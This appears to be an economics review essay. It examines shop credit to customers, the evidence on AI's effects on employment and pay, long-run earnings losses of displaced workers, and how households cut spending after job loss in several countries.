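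In an average month, a shop lent to about 12 percent of its customers, but those customers brought in over 30 percent of its revenue. Of the borrowers, 78 percent bought from no other shop. The owners reported spending about eight hours a week tracking and chasing debts, time that bad-debt figures don't include.

For 12 weeks the researchers assigned customers at random to one of three groups. One group shopped as usual. Another received a small discount, with the bill rounded down to the nearest five rupees. The third could take up to 100 rupees of goods on credit, about a day and a half of average income, and the researchers covered the shop's risk on that first loan. They designed the discount and the credit to cost the shops about the same, so that they could compare how well each won customers.

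Credit raised the share of customers who returned from about 74 percent to 92 percent, whereas the discount raised it by only about 4 percent. This is stronger evidence than the Tokyo surveys that lending can help a small shop more than price cuts.

The researchers covered only the first loan, but many owners kept lending at their own risk. After customers returned and repaid, the chance that the owner would lend to them again was about 70 percent, compared with about 17 percent without the experiment. The customers' total spending rose by about 20 percent, and the whole increase was on credit. That figure probably overstates how much more they consumed, because borrowers also moved some of their shopping from rival shops to the one that lent to them.

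Customers whom the researchers chose at random defaulted no more often than those the owners picked, and they repaid about 3.5 days sooner. The owners had evidently been turning away people who would have paid. In the researchers' model, an owner lent only to customers whose reliability, as the owner estimated it, was above a cutoff roughly 82 percent of the way up the range, and one repaid loan lowered that cutoff by 55 percent. The owners' caution is understandable, because they can learn whether a stranger pays only by risking stock on a trial loan, and a small shop cannot afford many losses. Alhorr (2024), in *Essays in Development Economics*, a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the experiment, suggests that subsidising trial loans could widen access to credit.

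Families that received credit were less likely to skip meals or go without medicine, and they borrowed less from friends and relatives. These results come from a customer survey, and the researchers call the evidence on consumption smoothing "suggestive" in their summary for a Wheeler Institute seminar. The shop records deserve more weight, but the researchers offered credit to ordinary customers at the till, few of whom are likely to have just lost their jobs. The low default rate therefore shows that owners underestimated how reliably their usual customers would repay. Customers with no wage might have repaid far less reliably.

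### Who is refused, and who never asks

Sungu, Alhorr and Srivastava showed 203 shop owners pairs of invented customers who were identical except for one feature, such as income, sex or caste, and asked which one they would give credit to. Owners preferred women, people with higher incomes and people who spent more, which makes sense if they were worried about repayment. They also favoured customers from higher castes and were least likely to choose Muslims.

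In the shops' records too, a customer who shared the owner's religion was 42 percent more likely to receive credit, and this held equally for Hindu and Muslim owners. If most shopkeepers in a district belong to one religion, families of another will find few shops willing to lend to them. Part of this preference seems to come from owners not knowing customers of other religions rather than from dislike, since the subsidised first loan increased later lending to those customers as much as to customers of the owner's religion.

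Income matters outside the experiment too. In the Indian national survey, 41.7 percent of households earning between 100,000 and 200,000 rupees a year owed money to shops in early 2022, compared with 31.7 percent of those earning less. The poorest presumably need to borrow most, so refusals by shopkeepers may explain part of the gap, although some very poor families may avoid debt. Ogasawara concedes that workers poorer than the Tsukishima machinists may have found credit harder to get, and cites a famous essay by a 1930s schoolchild about a rice dealer who refused to sell on credit.

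Strangers generally have trouble getting shop credit. *How Fintechs Could Digitize Store Credit in Arab World*, from CGAP, a partnership that promotes access to finance, proposes a shared database of repayment histories so that merchants could lend to people they do not know. The database would also help merchants refuse credit, which many feel social pressure to give. Shopkeepers who give in to that pressure lend to some people they expect to lose money on, which is another reason losses are hard to avoid.

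People can borrow heavily and still repay reliably in places where everyone knows everyone. In rural Pakistan in 1990, about 81 percent of households borrowed in some form, and village shopkeepers were an important source of short-term loans. Malik and Nazli (1999), in *Rural Poverty and Credit Use*, put the repayment rate on these loans at almost 100 percent. A villager would find it harder to run up a debt and disappear than a city tenant, who can move across town.

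Some people who could get credit may not ask for it, because asking means admitting need to someone they will meet again and risking a refusal. *The Price of Asking*, by Naso, Sun and colleagues, describes a planned experiment in rural Burundi in which each borrower will choose between a loan from an acquaintance and one from an anonymous app that charges 3 to 15 percent interest. If people choose the app when the acquaintance would be cheaper, the extra interest shows what they will pay to avoid asking. The experiment has no results yet and concerns personal lenders rather than shops. A shop tab may be less embarrassing, especially if many neighbours have one, and the Mumbai families' reduced borrowing from friends fits that idea. But asking a grocer to extend an old bill because you have lost your job is probably harder than asking him to open a new one.

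### When does it pay to lend?

Ehrlich and Nigam built a full economic model of lending between shops and customers, but a much simpler rule is enough to show why the cause of a customer's trouble matters. The rule and the amounts that follow are illustrative assumptions, not findings, except for one figure from Mumbai. A shop gains from lending if

k × V > d × C.

Here V is the shop's profit on everything the customer would buy in future, and k is how much the loan raises the chance that the customer stays. The chance that the customer never repays is d, and C is what the goods cost the shop. The left side is the expected profit from keeping the customer, and the right side is the expected loss on the loan.

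Suppose a customer who spends $50 a week at a shop asks for a week's groceries on credit. The goods cost the shop $45, so its profit is $5. Suppose also that k is 18 percentage points, the amount by which credit in Mumbai raised the share of customers who returned. One such customer is ill for a week and will then go back to work, while another has lost a job for good, will spend less from now on, and may soon move away.

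| | Ill for a week | Job lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly purchases afterwards | $50 | $30 |
| Weeks the customer would stay | 100 | 25 |
| Profit on those purchases (V) | $500 | $75 |
| Expected gain from lending (k × V) | $90 | $13.50 |
| Chance of not repaying (d) | 5% | 40% |
| Expected loss on one week's goods (d × C) | $2.25 | $18 |

The shop should lend to the sick customer, because the expected gain is forty times the expected loss. It should refuse the customer who has lost a job, or offer no more than about $37 of groceries on credit, because losing the job makes the debt riskier and the customer less worth keeping. But if this customer's chance of default were below 30 percent, the shop would still gain by lending for one week.

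In practice, the shopkeeper often cannot tell whether a customer will be back at work soon, and the customer may not know either. If the shopkeeper thinks the odds are even, the expected gain is about $52 and the expected loss is about $10 for each week of groceries, so it pays to lend for up to five weeks. Once the shopkeeper is 80 percent sure that the job is gone, the limit falls to just under two weeks. These limits are generous, because the risk of default would rise as the debt grew, and a customer who cannot pay may start to avoid the shop.

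A laid-off worker would therefore probably get credit at first and lose it as the weeks passed without a wage. A large debt might delay the cut-off. If refusing more credit would drive the customer away with the old bill unpaid, the shopkeeper has a reason to keep supplying small amounts in the hope of repayment. The rule also applies to one customer at a time and assumes that the shop's other customers are still paying.

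## What is AI doing to jobs and pay, and how long do such losses last?

How long a shopkeeper will lend to a laid-off customer depends on how soon the customer is likely to earn a wage again. For people whose work AI can do, the chance of recovering lost income depends partly on how they lost it. Employers can lay them off, never hire them, or pay them less for the same job, while freelancers can lose commissions. Economists know most about layoffs and hiring, and least about freelance work.

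### Layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that employers attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). According to a Labor Department survey, 7.4 million Americans were displaced from 2023 to 2025, meaning that their employers cut or automated their jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The AI count is less than 3 percent of that total, even though it covers six more months.

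The count could be too low because it leaves out firms that freeze hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries in June 2026. The count could also be too high, because some firms probably blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, suggests that some employers are cutting staff because they hired too many people during the pandemic, or to free up cash to invest in AI.

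The monthly figures also seem to reflect what firms announce more than what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that tallies announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total. In October they blamed it for 1,265, a 97 percent drop that a change in AI's abilities can't explain.

AI has had little visible effect on national unemployment so far. Economists call an occupation exposed if AI can do or speed up many of its tasks. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But Goldman finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which exceeds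 the total count of AI layoffs. However, these jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few graphic designers can quickly become electricians.

### People never hired

A firm that uses AI for the work of its junior staff can cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing juniors who leave or are promoted. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study employment, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Less than half of the gap is therefore an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that did not happen. The estimate depends on the old trend being a fair guide to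 what would have happened, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Payroll records are more informative because they show workers' ages. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July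 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI came into wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022 and before ChatGPT existed. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with the work.

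Danish evidence fits the AI explanation less well. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found the same decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. If chatbots were replacing juniors directly, the firms using them should have cut back more. But the Danish data end in December 2024, which may be too early to capture much of any decline caused by AI. With extra controls, the American decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. Firms without chatbots may also have hired less because they expected to adopt them soon.

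The white-collar slump is not uniform. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services, both exposed to AI, led a rise in job openings in October 2026 that took the national rate to its highest since May 2024. One month of openings is weak evidence, and many of them may be for experienced people. Overall, there is strong evidence that fewer young people are getting into exposed occupations. The evidence that AI is the main reason is suggestive, though it has grown stronger since 2024.

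Account books like those from Tokyo would not show this kind of loss, because a graduate who never gets a first office job has no fall in income to record.

### Lower pay and lost freelance work

The Danish study is also the best evidence on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to government records of monthly earnings and hours. They then compared how earnings changed after chatbots arrived for workers who used them and for similar workers who did not. The difference was close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. The result held for daily users. Users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'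 earnings, but they were too few to change the average.

If AI made a whole occupation less valuable, users and non-users would lose pay together, and comparing them would not reveal the loss. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly avoid this problem by using American payroll data to compare more exposed with less exposed occupations, and they find that base pay has changed little so far. But base pay leaves out bonuses, and employers seldom cut the cash wages of existing staff. A loss of this kind would probably begin as smaller pay rises, which take years to add up. A worker whose rise is one percentage point smaller every year earns almost 10 percent less after ten years than they otherwise would.

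Freelancers have no employer to steady their pay, and clients can reduce their orders at short notice. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on a large online platform after ChatGPT appeared. Those in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, won about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than other freelancers, and a strong record with past clients did not protect them. These figures cover the technology's first months, and it has since improved greatly, so current losses may be much larger.

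### Call centres and poorer countries

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries, where few people buy groceries on credit from a local shop. Evidence on call centres is more relevant to places where shop credit is common. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62 since 2009.

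The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, it used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's launch it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, also tracked where call-centre workers in middle-income countries went next. Of those who moved, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, software or similar roles, a move that raises median pay by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

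The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Companies may be moving calls there from richer countries while AI reduces the total number of calls that people answer. If so, the industry's growth could last some years and then stop.

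In Latin America, AI may push more workers into worse jobs than into unemployment. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) cites an estimate by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of the region's jobs, but that only 2 to 5 percent are at serious risk of automation. Formal workers, who have contracts and social insurance, are more exposed than informal ones.

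Montes-Rojas and his co-authors then simulate what happens when AI becomes cheaper. If AI replaces formal workers, more people work informally, but if it makes formal workers more productive, formal employment grows. These results follow from how they built the model, and they don't yet have data on which case applies. Still, a displaced bank clerk in Lima who cannot afford months without work could plausibly start selling food on the street, where her income would be lower and vary from day to day.

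### How many jobs might go, and how fast?

Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. In Humlum and Vestergaard's account of the debate, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the economist Daron Acemoglu are at opposite ends. Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey fall between them. Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's latest estimate, and McKinsey published Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), *Workforce in motion*.

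| Forecaster | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go, and unemployment reaches 10–20% | One to five years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | Up to 9% of workers displaced, and employment another 3% lower because of slower hiring | About a decade |
| McKinsey, 2026 | About 11 million Americans (range 6 to 16 million) may need a new occupation | A decade |
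| Acemoglu, 2025 | AI adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth | Ten years |

Goldman's economists have changed their estimate of job losses from AI. In August 2025 they expected 6 to 7 percent of workers to lose their jobs, with a range of 3 to 14 percent. They still assume that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent.

The unemployment rate a forecast implies depends heavily on how fast jobs are lost. If 9 percent of workers lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each needed six months to find another, about 0.45 percent of the workforce would be out of work because of AI at any moment, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If the same 9 percent lost their jobs within two years, the figure would be 2.25 percent. With so many people applying at once, the search might take a year, which would raise the figure to 4.5 percent.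 Reaching Amodei's 10 to 20 percent would require far more displacement, far longer searches, or both.

SIEPR describes a camp that sees AI as a "normal technology" that will change work gradually, as computers did, while new jobs replace old ones. On that view, ordinary turnover can absorb most of the change. In an occupation whose workers are spread evenly over 40-year careers, a quarter retire within ten years, so if employers hire nobody, it can shrink by a quarter through retirement alone. The people who would have entered the occupation then bear the loss, much as young workers in exposed occupations seem to be doing now. McKinsey thinks the American economy could create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces.

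Past experience gives some reason to doubt that AI will displace workers gradually. Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. Firms seem to put off reorganising until sales fall, and Briggs expects them to do the same with AI. Most of a decade's displacement could then come within a year or two, when other employers are also cutting back.

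### What displaced workers lost in the past

Nobody has yet followed workers who lost their jobs to AI for more than a couple of years, so evidence on lasting losses has to come from earlier layoffs. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania's administrative records on workers' earnings and their firms to compare long-serving workers who left struggling firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. Over the long term, the displaced workers lost on average 25 percent of their earnings a year. Losses varied little by age and sex, and more by local labour market and former industry. In the working-paper version, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) report substantial losses even among people who found new jobs in similar firms.

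Pennsylvania was probably an unusually bad case. In Connecticut, workers whose employers made mass layoffs initially earned over 30 percent less, but the loss was at most 15 percent after six years. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* attributes the difference to Pennsylvania's unusually large share of workers drawing unemployment benefits, since losses in both states fell mainly on that group. Workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession of 2007–09 were still earning 16 percent less five years later.

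Workers lose much more when they are laid off in a weak economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting later years at 5 percent. The men were under 50 and had worked for the same employer for at least three years (NBER, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*). Those laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost a total of 1.4 years of their old earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years. With the same discounting, these losses equal pay cuts of roughly 11 percent and 22 percent in each of the 20 years.

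*Understanding the Scarring Effect* suggests that this happens because employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards in a recession, so laid-off workers have to take lower-skilled jobs. People starting their careers face the same barrier. If firms do wait for recessions to automate, as Briggs expects, AI would displace people when losing a job hurts them most.

Losses also depend on how long a person is out of work. American administrative data show that workers who go almost straight from a mass layoff to a new job lose no pay on average, while those with a long gap lose a great deal for years. Part of this difference probably arises because employers hire the strongest candidates first.

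Early signs point to longer unemployment for people who lose jobs in AI-exposed occupations. Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman studied people who had lost such jobs since 2025. Lichtenberg reports that they took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five extra weeks to return to full-time work, and younger people about three. Mei calls these effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technological change. In data going back to 1979, people who lost jobs to technology had slower earnings growth in later years than other displaced workers and were persistently more likely to become unemployed again.

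Mei's estimate has two weaknesses. First, a worker who loses a job in an exposed occupation has not necessarily lost it to AI. Second, the one-year figure may come from the Labor Department's survey, which recorded who was working in January 2026. If so, only people who lost their jobs at the very start of 2025 can have been followed for a full year. More generally, displaced workers in the United States are doing worse than before. Of the long-serving full-time workers who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025 and found full-time work again, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, compared with about 62 percent in the previous survey.

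Older workers are less likely to find new work after losing a job. Among long-serving workers displaced in those years, 72.9 percent of people aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. In Goldman's historical data, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other people who lost jobs to technology. This is compatible with the payroll evidence on the young, because a 24-year-old who loses an office job may recover fairly quickly, while another of the same age never gets one.

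### Workers whose firm or occupation automates

Studies of automation find much smaller losses than studies of mass layoffs, mainly because they average over everyone whose work is at risk, including people who never lose a job. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) followed employees of Dutch firms from 2000 to 2016 and compared them before and after their firm made an unusually large investment in automation. Over the next five years, the average employee lost about a tenth of one year's pay. A Pennsylvania worker losing 25 percent of their pay each year would lose more than ten times as much over five years. Almost all of the Dutch loss came from days without work, and daily wages changed little. Older and longer-serving employees bore most of the loss.

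In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) studied Swedes whose occupations later shrank. Between 1986 and 2013, these workers earned 2 to 5 percent less in total than similar people in other occupations, a loss of about half a year's to nearly a year and a half's pay. Workers who began near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost 8 to 11 percent. The average loss is modest partly because occupations usually shrink gradually, so many people can stay until they retire or find a good alternative.

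Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of its network, city by city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have jobs as before, because clerical and service work grew to fill the gap. But ten years after their city switched, women who had been working as operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

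The operators' case supports the idea that the economy absorbs automation, but shows that this may not help the people who lost their jobs. The absorption also depended on clerical work growing at the time. Today office clerks are among the 11 occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard chose for their high exposure to AI, and McKinsey expects office and administrative support to be one of the main areas of decline.

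### Why a lost occupation costs more than a lost job

Part of a worker's pay is for knowledge that only the current employer values, such as how its systems work, and part is for skills that any firm hiring in the same occupation would want. A hypothetical bookkeeper might earn $48,000 a year, including $3,000 for knowledge of one firm and $9,000 for bookkeeping skill. If the firm closes, the bookkeeper can do the same work elsewhere for $45,000, about 6 percent less. If software takes over bookkeeping at every firm, no employer will pay for that skill either, and the bookkeeper's pay falls to $36,000, which is 25 percent less than before.

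Braxton and Taska (2023) tested this idea in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, using the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's requirements had changed. Changing requirements accounted for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. Workers who lacked the newly required skills had to move to lower-paying occupations where their old skills still had some use. Mei's finding that people who had spent less time in the lost job did better fits the same explanation, since they had less invested in one kind of work.

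Finding a new job is also harder when a whole occupation is shrinking. Bookkeepers who lose their jobs because one firm closes face the usual number of applicants and openings, but if bookkeeping itself is shrinking, they compete with each other for fewer openings, and the most similar occupations may be shrinking too. McKinsey estimates that only about one in seven workers in declining occupations can move into a growing one with little or no retraining, and that about 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Someone who has to study for two years before earning a full wage has a long temporary loss to cover on top of the permanent one.

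### What kind of income shock is this?

Past estimates suggest that long-serving workers who are laid off go months without a wage and then earn 10 to 25 percent less in the long run. In Tokyo in 1919, the average man who fell ill lost about 14 yen, or 2 percent of a year's earnings. The losses that Davis and von Wachter measured are 70 to 140 times as large relative to pay. Workers who keep their jobs but get smaller pay rises would lose less each year, but the loss could also last for the rest of their careers. Nobody yet knows whether people who aren't hired in the first place catch up later.

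So far, AI layoffs have been few and scattered, so most are close to individual shocks. Few of a laid-off copywriter's neighbours are likely to have lost their jobs to AI in the same month. That could change quickly where an industry exposed to AI employs many people in one city. If the Philippine outsourcing industry shrank by the 5.3 percent that call centres have lost worldwide, about 100,000 people would lose their jobs or never get one. A recession would spread the shock across whole trades and regions at once.

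Workers can foresee some of these losses. Goldman finds that American college students are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to less exposed jobs, and a call-centre worker can see two years of falling headcount. In Pennsylvania, workers' losses began before they left their firms, which gave them some warning. But it is much harder to predict when losses will come than to see that they are likely. The forecasts cover periods from one year to ten, and if layoffs come only in a recession, a worker would have to predict the recession too. Someone who expects to lose a job within ten years but does not know when has a reason to save steadily, while someone who believes Acemoglu's forecast has hardly any reason to save for a job loss.

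## How much do households cut spending after a job loss or a lasting pay cut?

Households that lose a job cut their spending by roughly 30 to 50 cents for each dollar of income they lose, counting unemployment benefits and other public payments as income. In theory, they should cut about 5 cents per dollar after a one-off loss and the full dollar after a permanent one, and most job losses lie between the two. The best estimates come from bank accounts, tax records and shop receipts, which cover tens of thousands of layoffs, while the Tokyo account books contain almost none. Economists know less about people who keep their jobs at lower pay. Estimates of the fall in spending after a lasting fall in income range from about two-thirds as large to equally large.

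### Job loss compared with other misfortunes

Before such records were available, economists relied on surveys of families, such as the American one that Cochrane used. He could not reject full insurance against strikes, spells of unemployment or forced moves, but he did reject it for long illness and involuntary job loss. In an earlier draft, *A Test of Consumption Insurance* (1988), Cochrane found that food spending between 1980 and 1983 grew 24 to 27 percentage points less in families whose head had lost a job involuntarily, leaving it about 21 to 23 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Growth was 11 to 14 points lower where the head had missed more than 100 days of work through illness, while shorter illnesses had no clear effect.

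The results for the other events are only weak evidence of full insurance, because failing to reject it does not show that families had it. In the draft's main sample, only 36 families had lost work to a strike. Their food spending grew 9.5 points less than other families' did, with a standard error of 8, so a fall as large as the one after job loss is possible. Only 18 families reported any weeks spent looking for work.

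Cochrane distrusted income as a measure of bad luck because families partly choose it. A couple who have a baby, for example, may work less and also spend differently. When he did use income, food spending moved by only 0.05 to 0.10 percent for each 1 percent change in income. Families who had lost a job were spending over a fifth less on food, although such a low elasticity alone would suggest that the families he studied were almost fully insured. An elasticity averages over all changes in income, many of which are probably small, planned or misreported, so it can be a poor guide to a rare and serious loss.

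### When unemployment benefits run out

*Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) uses bank records to track when households cut spending. It follows 182,000 American households that had JPMorgan Chase bank accounts and received unemployment insurance between 2014 and 2016. It measures spending on nondurable goods and services, such as groceries, fuel, restaurant meals and clothes. Its main results cover 17 states that paid benefits for exactly six months.

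Spending fell by 6 percent when unemployment began and by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ended, it fell by another 12 percent, more than in all the earlier months together. Household income stayed at about 83 percent of its former level while benefits lasted and 54 percent afterwards, because many households had another earner or other public payments. Both when unemployment began and when benefits ended, spending fell by roughly a third of a percent for each percent of income lost.

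After benefits ended, households spent 16 percent less on groceries, 15 percent less at drugstores and 14 percent less on medical bills, but almost as much as before on utilities, insurance and debts. Spending stayed lower for at least five months, so they were not just using up food they had at home. Tokyo's machinists cut food less than most other spending, but they had lost a few days' pay rather than a whole wage.

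Ganong and Noel used differences between states to check that the end of benefits caused the drop in spending. In Florida, where benefits lasted only four months, spending fell sharply when they ended and held steady after six months. In New Jersey, the first benefit payment often arrived in the same week as the last paycheque. Average income rose 10 percent that month and then dropped, and spending rose and dropped with it.

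The drop in spending when benefits end is a case of excess sensitivity because households know the end date from the start. Each month without a job offer is mildly bad news, so a household that plans ahead should cut its spending a little every month and have some savings when the payments stop. In Ganong and Noel's simulation of such households, spending declined gradually, with no extra drop in the month benefits ended.

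They considered several explanations that would leave households rational, and rejected them all:

- Households may be unable to borrow. But that would not stop them saving for a loss they expect, and even a simulated household with no savings and no credit cut its spending gradually.
- Small planning mistakes cost a household little, so it may not bother to avoid them. But then spending should react less where benefits make up more of a household's income, and it reacted slightly more.
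- People who stop work have more time to cook and shop around, which may explain why spending falls at retirement. But the unemployed gain no extra time when benefits end.
- Someone who has not found a job by the last month has learned something discouraging, because many others find one just then. The chance of finding work did rise, from 19 to 26 percent a month. But the rise would have to be more than twice as large to explain the drop.

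Ganong and Noel's own explanation is present bias, a tendency to give much more weight to today than to any later date. In the best-fitting version of their model, about a quarter of people value everything after the current month at half its worth, and the rest plan ahead fairly well. The present-biased share rises to a third by the last month of benefits because these people put off looking for work. The model also predicted spending in Florida much better than one where everybody plans ahead.

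The evidence against a simple lack of credit is strong, but the evidence for present bias is less direct. The model matches average spending, but Ganong and Noel couldn't tell whether some households cut back hard while others hardly changed, because monthly incomes and spending were too erratic. Whatever the cause, the worst cuts come late. Ganong and Noel estimate that extending benefits does four times as much to smooth spending as increasing the benefit amount. If people who lose jobs in AI-exposed occupations take a month longer to find work, as Goldman's estimates suggest, more of them will still be unemployed when benefits end.

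### What fills the gap in Denmark and Norway

Danish records show how households pay for the spending they do not cut. *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) linked accounts at the country's largest bank to government registers for 10,002 people who lost jobs between 2010 and 2015. It followed each person for up to two years afterwards, whether or not they found new work.

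Over this period, the average household lost wages worth 6.9 months of its former disposable income. Benefits and other public payments replaced 4.6 months' worth. The study counts the remaining 2.4 months as the income loss, so its headline figure, that spending cuts absorbed 30 percent of the loss, is for what was left after benefits. Dividing the same estimates by lost wages gives a very different picture:

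| Source | Share of lost wages | Share of the loss left after benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | 66% | – |
| Liquid savings | 17% | 49% |
| Lower spending | 10% | 30% |
| Private transfers and other income | 3% | 10% |
| Spouse's extra earnings | 2% | 7% |
| More borrowing or lower debt payments | 1% | 5% |

Assuming that families cut spending by 30 percent of a lost wage would overstate the cuts in Denmark threefold. The same assumption could badly understate the cuts in a country without benefits similar to Denmark's, because savings, relatives and lower spending would have to cover the two-thirds of the wage that the Danish state pays.

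The savings figure also includes money that households would otherwise have put aside. In the first month, they mostly drew down their accounts, but later much of the effect came from saving less, which only people who were already saving could do. Households with liquid savings of less than two months' income covered 41 percent of the loss by cutting spending, compared with 11 percent for households with more. People under 47 lost less income than older people but cut their spending more, because they had less in the bank.

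Total spending fell by about 6 percent when the job ended and stayed 4 to 5 percent below its old level for the rest of the two-year study. At the end of the study, the gap in wages was still almost half as large as at the start. The average household had used savings worth about 1.2 months of income, and many could not have done that again.

Danish workers also responded to advance warning. White-collar employees, who are entitled to at least three months' notice, began cutting their spending up to five months before the job ended. Blue-collar workers, who may get as little as a day's notice, kept spending as usual until the job ended. In the American evidence, by contrast, people who knew when their benefits would stop did little to prepare. Both findings may be true if most people plan ahead, because the minority who do not would be enough to produce a sharp drop in average spending.

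Norwegian tax records show a somewhat larger response. *The Consumption Expenditure Response to Unemployment* (Fagereng, Onshuus and Torstensen, 2024) compared people who became unemployed with similar people who did not, and calculated each household's yearly spending from its income and changes in its wealth. After-tax earnings from work fell by 10 to 15 percent immediately and stayed lower for the next four years. Spending fell by a third to a half of the lost earnings, or about 40 cents per dollar on average, and slightly more in recessions.

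Debt mattered as well as savings. Norwegian households with large debts cut their spending markedly even when they had plenty of money in the bank, and they kept putting much of their income towards the mortgage. A household's bank balance alone can therefore make it look safer than it is.

### Lump-sum severance pay in Brazil

In Brazil, laid-off workers get much of their support as a lump sum. Employers pay severance, and workers can withdraw money from a savings account that the employer had to pay into during the job. *Job displacement insurance and (the lack of) consumption-smoothing* (Gerard and Naritomi, 2021) studies 77,892 layoffs from registered jobs in the state of São Paulo between 2011 and 2013. On average, these workers were due a lump sum of 4.7 months' wages, and could also claim up to five monthly payments of unemployment insurance, worth about three-quarters of their old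 wage.

Workers raised their spending by about 35 percent when they lost their jobs, whereas people who expected lower earnings would have saved most of the lump sum. Once all the benefits had run out, the workers were spending 14 percent less than before the job loss, and those who still had no registered job after a year were spending 17 percent less.

The figures come from shop receipts, which consumers in São Paulo can link to their identity number to earn tax rebates. The receipts leave out rent and services and record about a quarter of household spending on goods. More frequent requests for receipts probably don't explain the jump in recorded spending after a layoff, because workers fired for misconduct, who therefore received no benefits, cut their recorded spending immediately and kept it low. The jump was about as large among people who found a new job at once, so free time for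 shopping does not explain it. Food purchases rose too, so people were probably not just replacing a fridge or a phone.

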